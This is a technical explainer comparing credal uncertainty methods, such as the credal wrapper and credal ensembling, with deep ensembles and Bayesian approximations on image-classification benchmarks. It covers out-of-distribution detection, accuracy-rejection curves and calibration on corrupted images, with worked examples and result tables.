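# How credal methods compare with deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations in benchmark tests

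## What is compared, and how the tests are scored

Credal methods express how uncertain a neural network's classification is. For each input, an ordinary classifier returns one probability distribution over the possible classes, while a credal method returns a set of distributions that it treats as plausible. The size of the set can show how much uncertainty about the right distribution remains after training. The set is called a credal set when it is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The idea goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi and is decades older than deep learning.

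Most credal versions of deep networks date from 2024 or later, when the field already had other methods for estimating uncertainty. The best known is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. MC dropout, variational Bayesian networks and the Laplace approximation approximate full Bayesian inference over a network's weights with less computation. Researchers who propose a credal method usually argue for it by running it against some of these older methods on the same data. The tests come in a few standard forms, and readers need to know what each one measures to interpret its scores.

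### What one softmax output leaves out

A classification network ends in a layer that computes one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and users read them as probabilities. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs can return 0.5 for each class both when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell which animal it shows and when it shows a tractor, which was not in the training data.

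Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the data, as with the blurred photograph, and epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with the tractor. More training data could reduce only the epistemic kind. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of ensemble and Bayesian methods, stress that the split depends on the chosen model and its input features. The uncertainty from the blur is irreducible for a network that gets only that photograph, but a second picture from a steadier camera would remove part of it.

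A softmax output can express only aleatoric uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that a probabilistic model represents uncertainty about the outcome but not about whether its own distribution is correct. An output of 0.5 means that the odds are even, but no output can express that the odds could be either even or nine to one and that the training data do not settle which.

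In practice the tractor could come out as a dog with probability 0.98 rather than 0.5, because deep networks often return confident wrong answers for inputs unlike their training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects published warnings about this from 2017 to 2024. In one, Hein and colleagues say that a softmax classifier's output cannot be used to tell that an input is far from the training data.

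This is a limit of the softmax output, and a single network can do better with a different measure. Gillis and Trappenberg describe methods that measure, in one pass, how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Ensembles, Bayesian approximations and most credal methods instead collect several distributions for the same input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty separately, illustrates what the extra distributions add. If every member of an ensemble returns the uniform distribution over three classes, the average is uniform. The average is also uniform if every member is certain of one class and a third of the members pick each class. Only the spread of the individual outputs distinguishes the first case, where the members agree that the classes are equally likely, from the second, where they contradict each other.

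### How the older methods produce several predictions

A deep ensemble is several copies of the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights and usually with the training images in a different order. Every test input goes through all of the copies. Five copies are common, and published comparisons with credal methods use between five and twenty. Ten copies need ten training runs and ten passes per test image.

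The ensemble is also the most important baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it has consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks, though its lead narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated. The usual explanation for its success, from Fort and colleagues in 2020, is that a large network has many different weight settings that fit the training data about equally well, separated by regions of poor fit. Networks trained from different random starts end up in separate regions of good fit, so they can agree on the training data and still differ elsewhere.

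The remaining methods are based on Bayes' rule, which uses the training data to update a prior distribution over the network's weights. The result is a posterior distribution, which describes the weight settings that remain plausible. The ideal prediction averages over the whole posterior, but computing that average is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so each method uses a simpler approximation.

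A variational Bayesian network learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, twice as many quantities as an ordinary network learns. Training adjusts them so that the joint distribution of these independent Gaussians is as close as possible to the true posterior. At test time, one draws a full set of weights, runs the input through the network, and repeats. The *probly* paper (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package and a benchmark built with it, uses 100 draws.

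MC dropout is simpler. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step, which keeps the units from relying too heavily on one another. It is normally turned off for testing, but MC dropout leaves it on and runs the same input many times, with a different random subset of units active in each pass. The probly benchmark uses 100 passes with half of the units off. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that these passes can be treated as samples from a particular, rather restrictive approximation to the posterior. The method requires one training run plus the extra passes.

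A Laplace approximation starts with a network trained as usual and measures how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. It then places a Gaussian over the weights that is wide in directions where the loss hardly rises, because the weights could have been quite different there without hurting the fit, and narrow where the loss rises sharply. Doing this for all weights takes a lot of computation, so practitioners often restrict it to the last layer. They can then sample last layers from the Gaussian and collect a prediction from each, or use a formula that approximates the average prediction without sampling. The method requires no retraining, but the last-layer version treats all earlier weights as known exactly.

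In their usual form, all of these Bayesian approximations sample near one trained solution, so their samples tend to resemble one another more than separately trained networks do. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the methods' underestimates of epistemic uncertainty to this. This similarity also makes a credal method's win over MC dropout weaker evidence than a win over a deep ensemble of the same size.

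### From a list of predictions to a credal set

Each of these methods can produce a finite list of distributions for each input, and such a list is enough to define a credal set. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this to make their comparison fair. They take the same list from a variational network, MC dropout or an ensemble, and treat it once as a sample and once as a credal set.

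There are two common ways to build the set. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the kind of disagreement they have in mind with three weather forecasters, who assign these probabilities to rain, sun and cloud:

- forecaster 1: 0.2, 0.6, 0.2
- forecaster 2: 0.1, 0.2, 0.7
- forecaster 3: 0.7, 0.1, 0.2

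For an interval credal set one takes the lowest and the highest value for each class. Rain gets the interval from 0.1 to 0.7, sun from 0.1 to 0.6, and cloud from 0.2 to 0.7. The set contains every distribution whose three probabilities respect these bounds and add up to one. In symbols, for a list p₁, …, pₙ and every class k:

lowest pᵢ(k) ≤ p(k) ≤ highest pᵢ(k)

For a convex-hull credal set one takes all weighted averages of the forecasts themselves:

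p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1

The hull always lies inside the interval set, which is usually larger. For example, the forecast (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) is in the interval set because it satisfies all three intervals. It is outside the hull because a weighted average of the forecasters can give rain a probability of 0.1 only if all the weight is on forecaster 2, which gives sun a different probability, 0.2. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which introduces the method CreDRO, that the two sets coincide when there are only two classes. They prefer intervals partly because the uncertainty measure is quicker to compute on them.

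Neither construction guarantees that the set contains the true class probabilities. If all ten networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, the intervals will be narrow and wrong. Some credal methods try to improve on this by changing how the networks are trained, so that they differ for more informative reasons than their random starting weights.

### Two formulas, and two inputs on which they disagree

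To rank inputs by uncertainty one has to turn each list or set into a single number. The usual choices on both sides use Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k), summed over the classes k

With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain prediction has entropy 0, an even choice between two classes has entropy 1, and the maximum for ten classes is about 3.32. (Some papers use natural logarithms, which rescales every value and leaves the ranking alone.)

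For an ensemble or a Bayesian sample the standard epistemic measure is mutual information. Write p̄ for the averaged prediction:

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(pₙ)] / n

The entropy of the members' average prediction is taken as the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' predictions is taken as the aleatoric part, since it is the spread that remains within each prediction. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, and it is zero when all members return the same distribution.

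For a credal set the usual measure is the entropy difference:

entropy difference = highest H(p) in the set − lowest H(p) in the set

The highest entropy in the credal set represents total uncertainty, the lowest represents the aleatoric part, and the difference between them represents the epistemic part. Finding the highest and lowest values generally takes a small numerical search, but it is easy with two classes because entropy peaks at a probability of 0.5 and falls on both sides. If the probability interval contains 0.5, the highest entropy is 1 bit. Otherwise, it is at the end of the interval nearer to 0.5. The lowest entropy is always at the end farther from 0.5.

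Although the formulas share so much, they can rank inputs differently, as an example with two classes and ten ensemble members shows. For input A, nine members give the first class a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.5. For input B, five members give the first class 0.99 and five give it 0.6.

| Quantity, entropies in bits | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability of the first class | 0.941 | 0.795 |
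| Entropy of the average | 0.3235 | 0.7318 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.1727 | 0.5259 |
| **Mutual information** | **0.151** | **0.206** |
| Interval for the first class | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.6 to 0.99 |
| Highest entropy in the credal set | 1.0000 | 0.9710 |
| Lowest entropy in the credal set | 0.0808 | 0.0808 |
| **Entropy difference** | **0.919** | **0.890** |

Input B is more uncertain than input A when measured by mutual information, but less uncertain when measured by the entropy difference. Both measures are calculated from the same predictions, so the ranking changes only because the formula does.

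The reversal occurs because the entropy difference in this example depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities in the list. For input A, the other eight members could take any values between 0.5 and 0.99 and the result would still be 0.919. Mutual information is an average, so one outlier out of ten has a limited effect on it. If the ensemble for input A grew to a hundred members, with ninety-nine at 0.99 and one at 0.5, mutual information would drop to about 0.022 while the entropy difference would stay at 0.919. Adding members can never shrink the interval set, so as an ensemble grows, the entropy difference can only rise or stay the same, on both familiar and foreign inputs.

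A measure that depends on one network out of ten can be useful or misleading. If that network is well trained and gives an input near-even class probabilities, this may be the early sign of trouble one is looking for, and averaging would dilute it. If the network simply trained badly, it will cause false alarms throughout the data. The credal ensembling method has a setting that drops the members farthest from the average before it builds the hull. In the probly benchmark, Hofman and colleagues keep every member because earlier tests gave the best results that way. This supports the view that the outlying members carry some signal, at least on the data in those tests. Other uncertainty measures exist for both representations, and using them can change the ranking again.

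### Out-of-distribution detection

There is no ground truth for which of two inputs has more epistemic uncertainty. No dataset records how much a particular network failed to learn about a particular image, and the amount would change with every retraining. Researchers can, however, check a prediction against a test image's correct label. They can also estimate aleatoric uncertainty with the dataset CIFAR-10H, which supplies around 51 human judgements for each image in a standard test set. The split among these judgements approximates the true distribution over labels, so researchers can even check whether a credal set contains that distribution.

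Researchers therefore use a test in which they know which inputs should be more uncertain. They train a network on one collection of images and then give it images from another. Its epistemic uncertainty should be higher on these than on new images of the kind it was trained on. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes this test, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, as a commonly used proxy for the quality of credal predictions, and most of the evidence for credal methods comes from it. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) relays the objection that these uncertainties concern an input's label, not where the input comes from.

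The protocol is short. In the probly benchmark it runs as follows:

1. Train the network on the familiar dataset only.
2. Take that dataset's test images and the test images of a foreign dataset, apply the same resizing and other preprocessing to both, and cut the larger collection down to the size of the smaller.
3. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of every image, with whatever measure belongs to the method.
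4. Treat the uncertainty as a score for "foreign" and compute the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

That curve plots the share of foreign images caught against the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen foreign image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 and three foreign ones score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The foreign image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.30 against 0.40), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some papers multiply by a hundred, so 94.8 in one table and 0.948 in another are the same result. The figure after a ± sign is normally the variation between repeated training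 runs, often only three.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A method can report very large uncertainties for every image and still reach an AUROC of 1 if every foreign image scores higher than every familiar one. Mutual information and the entropy difference can therefore be compared even though their values differ widely in size. The AUROC does not directly measure whether predictions are accurate or whether a user could interpret an uncertainty value on its own. In the example with two inputs, the entropy difference orders the pair correctly if A is foreign and B is familiar, and mutual information does so if B is foreign and A is familiar.

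One reason to score epistemic rather than total uncertainty here is that a familiar collection contains ambiguous images, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. These images have high total uncertainty even though they are not foreign, so a detector based on total uncertainty may flag them. A good epistemic score should be low for them. Even so, many studies of Bayesian networks and ensembles use total uncertainty for detection, and Wang and colleagues report both in their work on the credal wrapper.

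How hard the test is depends almost entirely on the choice of foreign data. Near OOD data resemble the training data and far OOD data do not. The usual pairs are these:

| Training data | Foreign test data | Contents | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 50,000 training images, 32×32 pixels, ten classes of animals and vehicles | CIFAR-100 | small photographs in the same format, 100 other classes | near |
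| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | house-number digits from Google Street View | far |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | scenes from 365 categories | far |
| ImageNet: about 1.28 million training images, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard | 49,000 images from classes easy to confuse with the training classes | near |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 categories | near |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | photographs of wild species | far |
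| ImageNet | Textures | 5,640 close-ups of surfaces in 47 categories | far |

Some "foreign" images in older test sets for ImageNet showed objects from the thousand training classes. A method that correctly recognises such a mislabelled image and reports low uncertainty loses points for it. NINCO was built to avoid this problem, and every image in it was inspected individually.

CIFAR-10 has a different weakness. The networks in these experiments already classify it with an accuracy of about 95% or more and separate house numbers from animals rather well, so there is limited room for any method to do better than the others. ImageNet leaves more room, but an ensemble takes far longer to train on it. The probly paper reports about 25 hours to train an ensemble-based model on ImageNet, against 5 on CIFAR-10, even though its ImageNet networks are only fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Most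 credal papers have therefore relied mainly on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy-rejection curves

The next, more practical test is selective prediction, which measures whether the uncertainty score identifies the cases a classifier would get wrong. For example, a hospital might let a classifier pass its most doubtful cases to a doctor.

To draw an accuracy-rejection curve, one has the method classify every image in the test set and sorts the images by uncertainty. One then removes the most uncertain images in steps of, say, one per cent, computing the accuracy on the rest each time, until almost nothing remains. The curve plots this accuracy against the share of images rejected. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), the curve rises as more images are rejected if mistakes are more common among the uncertain predictions. If the uncertainty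 scores are no better than random numbers, the curve stays nearly flat, because each step removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

The summary score is the area under the curve, which depends on both the network's accuracy and how well its uncertainty score ranks its mistakes. A network with 90% accuracy and an uninformative uncertainty score has a flat curve and an area of 0.900. With a perfect uncertainty score, which ranks every mistake above every correct answer, its accuracy would reach 100% after a tenth of the images were rejected, and its area would be about 0.995. A network with 95% accuracy and an uninformative uncertainty score has an area of 0.950, which is more than the 90% network would get with an uncertainty score that achieved half of the possible gain. A more accurate classifier can therefore win this test without being any better at identifying its own mistakes.

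Wang and colleagues correct for this in the CreDRO paper by also reporting a normalised curve. With A(r) for the accuracy after rejecting a share r of the images, they plot

(A(r) − A(0)) / (100% − A(0))

which is the share of the possible improvement that rejection has delivered so far. Another way to remove the problem is to compare only scores that come from the same networks, as Wang and colleagues do in their comparison of sets and samples. The starting accuracy is then equal for everyone. The price is that differences become very small, because different scores often reject much the same images and there are few mistakes left to find.

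Papers also differ in which uncertainty they sort by. A classifier may well get an ambiguous image wrong even if it has learned everything there is to learn. Someone who wants to avoid mistakes should reject that image too, which is a reason to sort by total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues (2025) make this argument formally. They use total uncertainty for rejection and find that mutual information works best for OOD detection. The probly benchmark follows the same division. Both 2026 studies by Wang and colleagues reject by epistemic uncertainty because that is what they set out to evaluate. Rejection scores from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same dataset.

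If the averaged probabilities are right, the prediction for input A is wrong about 6% of the time and the prediction for input B about 20% of the time, so B should be rejected first. Ranking by mutual information or by the entropy of the average puts B first, but ranking by either credal measure (the entropy difference or the highest entropy in the set) puts A first. On a pair like this, the credal measures do worse at rejection, though they may still be useful for spotting foreign images.

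### Corrupted test images

Foreign images are an extreme case. In use, a classifier more often receives the right kind of image in poor condition, so there are also corrupted copies of standard test sets. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the original test images, each at five levels of severity. Every original image thus has 75 damaged versions, all with the correct label. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet.

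Researchers use these copies in two ways. Many credal papers reuse the OOD protocol, treating the clean test images as familiar and the damaged ones as foreign, and compute an AUROC for each level of severity. This rewards a method whose uncertainty rises when image quality falls. The older practice, which Ovadia and colleagues established in 2019, is to track accuracy and calibration as severity increases. Calibration means that stated confidence matches actual success, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To stay calibrated on damaged images, a network's confidence must fall in step with its accuracy. The usual score, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so lower is better.

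A network can do well on one of these two uses and badly on the other. If fog made no difference to a network's output, its accuracy and calibration would be the same on foggy images as on clear ones, but its AUROC for telling the two apart would be 0.5, the score for guessing. A high AUROC on corrupted data therefore counts in a method's favour only to the extent that the corruption leads to mistakes. More severe corruption also doesn't always have to be easier to detect. The severity levels follow a human sense of how bad an image looks, and Wang and colleagues note in the CreDRO paper that there is no consensus that detection scores should rise steadily from one level to the next.

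## The credal wrapper: the same trained networks read in two ways

Most comparisons between a credal method and a deep ensemble change both how the networks are trained and which formula turns their outputs into an uncertainty score. If the credal method wins, either could be the reason. The credal wrapper needs no training of its own. It treats the predictions of an ordinary ensemble or Bayesian network as a credal set, so the same predictions can get both a mutual information score and a credal score, and any difference must come from how the predictions are read. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in a 2024 preprint, and Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) extended the experiments in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

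### From class intervals back to one prediction

The wrapper turns the members' predictions into an interval credal set and takes the difference between the set's upper and lower entropy as the epistemic uncertainty. The preprint's motivation is that most papers average five predictions or fewer. Such an average can be confident and wrong when most members make the same mistake and only a minority favour the right class, whereas the intervals still include the minority's predicted probabilities.

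To classify an image one still needs a single distribution. The wrapper uses the intersection probability, which Fabio Cuzzolin, one of the paper's authors, had proposed earlier for probability intervals in general. With L(k) and U(k) for the lower and upper bound of class k, it is

p*(k) = L(k) + α · (U(k) − L(k)), where α = (1 − Σ L(k)) / Σ (U(k) − L(k))

The intersection probability of each class lies the same fraction α of the way up its interval, where α is the only value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three weather forecasters of the previous section, the intervals were 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud. The lower bounds add up to 0.4 and the widths to 1.6, so α is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. The intersection probability is then 0.325 for rain, 0.2875 for sun and 0.3875 for cloud, close to the plain average of 0.333, 0.300 and 0.367. The midpoints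 of the intervals can't be used as probabilities because they add up to 1.2.

The two predictions differ when most members agree and one does not. Suppose four members of a five-member ensemble return (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the fifth returns (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The average gives the first class 0.864, while the intersection probability gives it 0.69. The second value is halfway between 0.98 and 0.40 because the formula returns the midpoint whenever the members produce only two different distributions, however many members produce each one. The intersection probability is therefore usually less confident than the average when a single member disagrees with the rest.

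The extra computation is the numerical search for the highest and lowest entropy. Wang and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds per image for ten classes and 87 for a hundred, compared with a few thousandths of a millisecond for mutual information. The five ResNet-50 networks took about 940 milliseconds on the same processor, so the search adds less than 1% to the running time for ten classes and about 9% for a hundred. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they shortened the search by keeping the 19 or 49 most probable classes and merging the rest into one. This slightly reduces detection accuracy. With all hundred classes, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN would have been 80.55 instead of 80.22.

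Every image still has to go through all the members of the ensemble. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* by training a single network to reproduce the intervals that the wrapper gets from five.

### Detection scores on identical members

The main experiments use ensembles of five networks and cover five architectures. Four are convolutional (VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2), and the fifth, ViT-B, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The foreign data are SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs from 200 ImageNet classes) and, for networks trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O contains images from outside the thousand ImageNet classes, selected because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence.

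Each figure is an average over 15 runs. For the three larger architectures, the 15 ensembles come from a pool of only 15 trained networks, so they share members and the reported spread understates how much independent ensembles would vary.

The table lists AUROC × 100 for all the ensembles, sorted by the gap between the two epistemic scores. The last column shows the entropy of the averaged prediction, the total-uncertainty score that many ensemble studies use for detection.

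| Network | Familiar / foreign data | Mutual information | Entropy difference | Gap | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 73.83 | 80.22 | +6.39 | 78.53 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 89.58 | 93.77 | +4.19 | 94.80 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 81.41 | 84.87 | +3.46 | 84.10 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 77.71 | 80.71 | +3.00 | 79.80 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 89.74 | 91.96 | +2.22 | 91.20 |
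| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 78.80 | 81.00 | +2.20 | 80.75 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 82.27 | 84.28 | +2.01 | 83.81 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 86.87 | 88.78 | +1.91 | 88.80 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 95.76 | 97.60 | +1.84 | 97.55 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 87.52 | 89.20 | +1.68 | 88.46 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 81.18 | 82.53 | +1.35 | 82.64 |
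| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 88.49 | 89.80 | +1.31 | 89.55 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 92.32 | 93.55 | +1.23 | 93.41 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 87.40 | 88.63 | +1.23 | 88.47 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 87.94 | 89.16 | +1.22 | 88.96 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR-100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 85.29 | 86.23 | +0.94 | 86.45 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet / ImageNet-O | 65.70 | 66.20 | +0.50 | 50.20 |

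The entropy difference beats mutual information in all seventeen rows. The five largest gaps come from SVHN, the far OOD set, and the smallest comes from ImageNet. The ImageNet result is probably weak evidence about the wrapper at that scale. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to train on ImageNet from scratch, so they retrained one pretrained ResNet-50 for three epochs at a very low learning rate, with a different random seed for each member. Unlike the members of a normal deep ensemble, these all started from the same weights and had little opportunity to diverge, so there was less disagreement to measure.

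Wang and colleagues use two variational networks as Bayesian baselines, BNNR (local reparameterisation) and BNNF (Flipout), which differ only in how they sample random weights during training. They drew five predictions from each, using VGG16 and ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. A ResNet-50 version did not fit in the graphics card's memory. The experiments include neither MC dropout nor a Laplace approximation.

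On VGG16, the wrapper gains 1.20 points for BNNR and 0.87 for BNNF against SVHN, and 0.93 and 0.72 against Tiny-ImageNet. On ResNet-18, the four gains are between 0.08 and 0.16 points. The smallest, from 88.32 to 88.40 for BNNR against SVHN, is a tie for practical purposes. The spread between runs is more than 1.2 points, but it mostly reflects differences between the trained networks, which affect both readings alike. Testing whether the 0.08 gain is more than noise would require the spread of the paired differences, which the paper does not report.

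Mutual information never wins, but it is a weak baseline here, as the last column of the table shows. In all sixteen CIFAR rows, the plain entropy of the average detects foreign images better than mutual information does. It also beats the wrapper's entropy difference in four of them, by 1.03 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and by at most 0.22 in the other three. For the Bayesian networks, it wins five of eight comparisons. Using the better of the ensemble's two usual scores reduces the wrapper's largest lead from 6.39 points to 1.69.

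Ensemble distribution distillation, another baseline, supports the same conclusion. It trains one network to imitate an ensemble by predicting a distribution over class distributions. On VGG16 it scores 91.21 against SVHN, higher than mutual information on the five networks it imitates.

The wrapper's own total-uncertainty score, the highest entropy in the credal set, beats the entropy of the average in every case, by 0.2 to 2.2 points for the CIFAR ensembles. I think this lead is the fairer estimate of what the interval reading adds on these datasets, because both scores measure total uncertainty and the entropy of the average is the stronger of the older scores.

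### Calibration on clean and corrupted images

Replacing the average by the intersection probability barely changes which class wins. The VGG16 ensemble classifies 93.57% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly with the average and 93.47% with the intersection probability, and for ResNet-18 the two figures are 93.36% and 93.35%. What changes is the confidence, and with it the expected calibration error, for which lower is better:

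| Predictions from | Clean images: average | Clean images: intersection | Corrupted images: average | Corrupted images: intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, VGG16 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.314 | 0.200 |
| Ensemble, ResNet-18 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.304 | 0.224 |
| BNNR, VGG16 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.470 | 0.416 |
| BNNR, ResNet-18 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.498 | 0.460 |

On clean images the ensembles get worse, and the VGG16 error more than doubles. Their averages were already well calibrated, and the less confident intersection probability most likely overshoots. The Bayesian networks started out worse calibrated and improve. On corrupted images everything improves, but those figures describe networks that have nearly failed. Averaged over all types and levels of damage, they classify between 22% and 27% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. At that accuracy almost any reduction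 in confidence brings a lower calibration error, so the test cannot show that the intersection probability reduces confidence by the right amount. (The wrapper also detects the corrupted images themselves better than mutual information does.)

### Why the interval reading might separate foreign images better

The usual explanation is that ensemble members disagree more on out-of-distribution images, and that a single outlying member is enough to widen an interval, while its effect on mutual information is diluted. Wang and colleagues plot a few credal sets for a simplified three-class problem, and the sets are visibly larger for out-of-distribution and misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. These few plots are weak evidence, but their other experiments can test the explanation's predictions.

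If unusual members carry the signal, the wrapper should gain more from a longer list of predictions, since a longer list is more likely to contain one. It should also gain little from a short list of variational samples, since these resemble one another. The experiments that vary the number of predictions, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, fit both expectations:

| Source of predictions | Number | SVHN: mutual information | SVHN: entropy difference | SVHN: gap | Tiny-ImageNet: gap |
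|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, ResNet-50 | 3 | 89.64 | 91.97 | +2.33 | +1.26 |
| Ensemble, ResNet-50 | 5 | 89.26 | 93.50 | +4.24 | +1.82 |
| Ensemble, ResNet-50 | 10 | 90.54 | 95.03 | +4.49 | +1.87 |
| Ensemble, ResNet-50 | 25 | 91.31 | 95.84 | +4.53 | +1.76 |
| BNNR, ResNet-18 | 5 | 88.32 | 88.40 | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| BNNR, ResNet-18 | 10 | 88.46 | 88.61 | +0.15 | +0.31 |
| BNNR, ResNet-18 | 50 | 88.43 | 88.93 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
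| BNNR, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 87.24 | 89.36 | +2.12 | +2.95 |

The gap keeps growing for the Bayesian network, though at 1,000 samples more than half of the growth on SVHN comes from a fall in mutual information. The ensemble's gap levels off after five members.

In the ensemble rows, five members read as intervals detect foreign images better (93.50) than 25 members with mutual information (91.31), so Wang and colleagues correctly infer that the wrapper saves computation. But the plain entropy of the average does better still (94.78) with the same five members.

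Adding predictions cannot help forever, because it can widen the intervals but never narrow them. If the posterior gives some chance to every possible distribution, then with enough samples every interval runs from 0 to 1 for every image, and the score no longer distinguishes one image from another. The paper discusses this limit and points out that people use few samples in practice. Its run with 1,000 samples shows no sign of the problem.

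An alternative explanation has less to do with unusual members. If even one member is nearly certain of a class, the lowest entropy in the credal set is close to zero, so the entropy difference nearly equals the highest entropy. For many images, the entropy difference therefore behaves like a total-uncertainty score. Total uncertainty works better than mutual information on the CIFAR pairs, so the entropy difference could beat mutual information just by resembling total uncertainty. In all sixteen CIFAR rows, the highest entropy alone does better than the entropy difference, so subtracting the lowest entropy hurts there. On ImageNet-O, the subtraction raises the score from 54.87 to 66.20, presumably because the images were selected to be ones that a ResNet-50 is confident about.

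Two of the paper's side experiments help to distinguish between the explanations. One replaces the entropy difference with the generalised Hartley measure, which depends only on the size of the credal set. This measure distributes a total weight of 1 over groups of classes, according to how much probability the intervals leave unassigned within each group, and averages log₂ of the group sizes. With two classes, it equals the width of the interval. Computing it requires going through every subset of the classes, 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and too many to compute for CIFAR-100, so the test covers only CIFAR-10, with VGG16 networks. The wrapper still beats mutual information in all six comparisons, but by 0.18 to 0.63 points, compared with 0.72 to 2.22 for the entropy difference. So between a quarter and a half of the original gain remains when the score reflects only how far the members spread, and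 the rest seems to depend on the entropy formula.

In the other experiment, the authors took five ResNet-50 members and turned one randomly chosen prediction per image into a certain one, with probability 1 on a single class. One might expect this to ruin a method that depends on extremes. Instead the AUROC against SVHN rose from 93.77 to 94.92. The rival explanation accounts for this rather well. A certain prediction has entropy 0, so the lowest entropy in every set becomes 0 and the entropy difference turns into the highest entropy, which is the better score on this pair anyway. (Strictly, the two scores should then coincide. The paper reports 94.92 and 95.24, so the numerical search may not always find the lowest entropy. In the preprint the authors blame solver errors for another small anomaly.)

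I think both explanations are partly right, with the spread of the members adding a modest amount and the resemblance to total uncertainty adding more, at least on CIFAR-10.

### Credal ensembling, and what happens without the outliers

If unusual members carry useful information, removing them should hurt performance. Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke (2025), in *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification*, present a method that can do this, though they designed it to keep a few bad members from making the credal set too large. For each input, the method computes a representative prediction, such as the average, and measures how far each member's prediction lies from it. It then discards a chosen share of the most distant predictions and takes the convex hull of the rest. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on choosing which examples to label next, refusing uncertain cases and predicting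 sets of classes, but not on OOD detection.

The detection results come from Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, who needed credal ensembling as a baseline. They found no official code for neural networks and wrote their own version with the Euclidean distance. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, three times over, and varied the discarded share. The AUROC, again multiplied by a hundred, fell with every increase:

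| Share discarded | Members left | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| 20% | 16 | 95.0 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| 40% | 12 | 94.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 60% | 8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 93.7 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| 90% | 2 | 92.1 | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| 95% | 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

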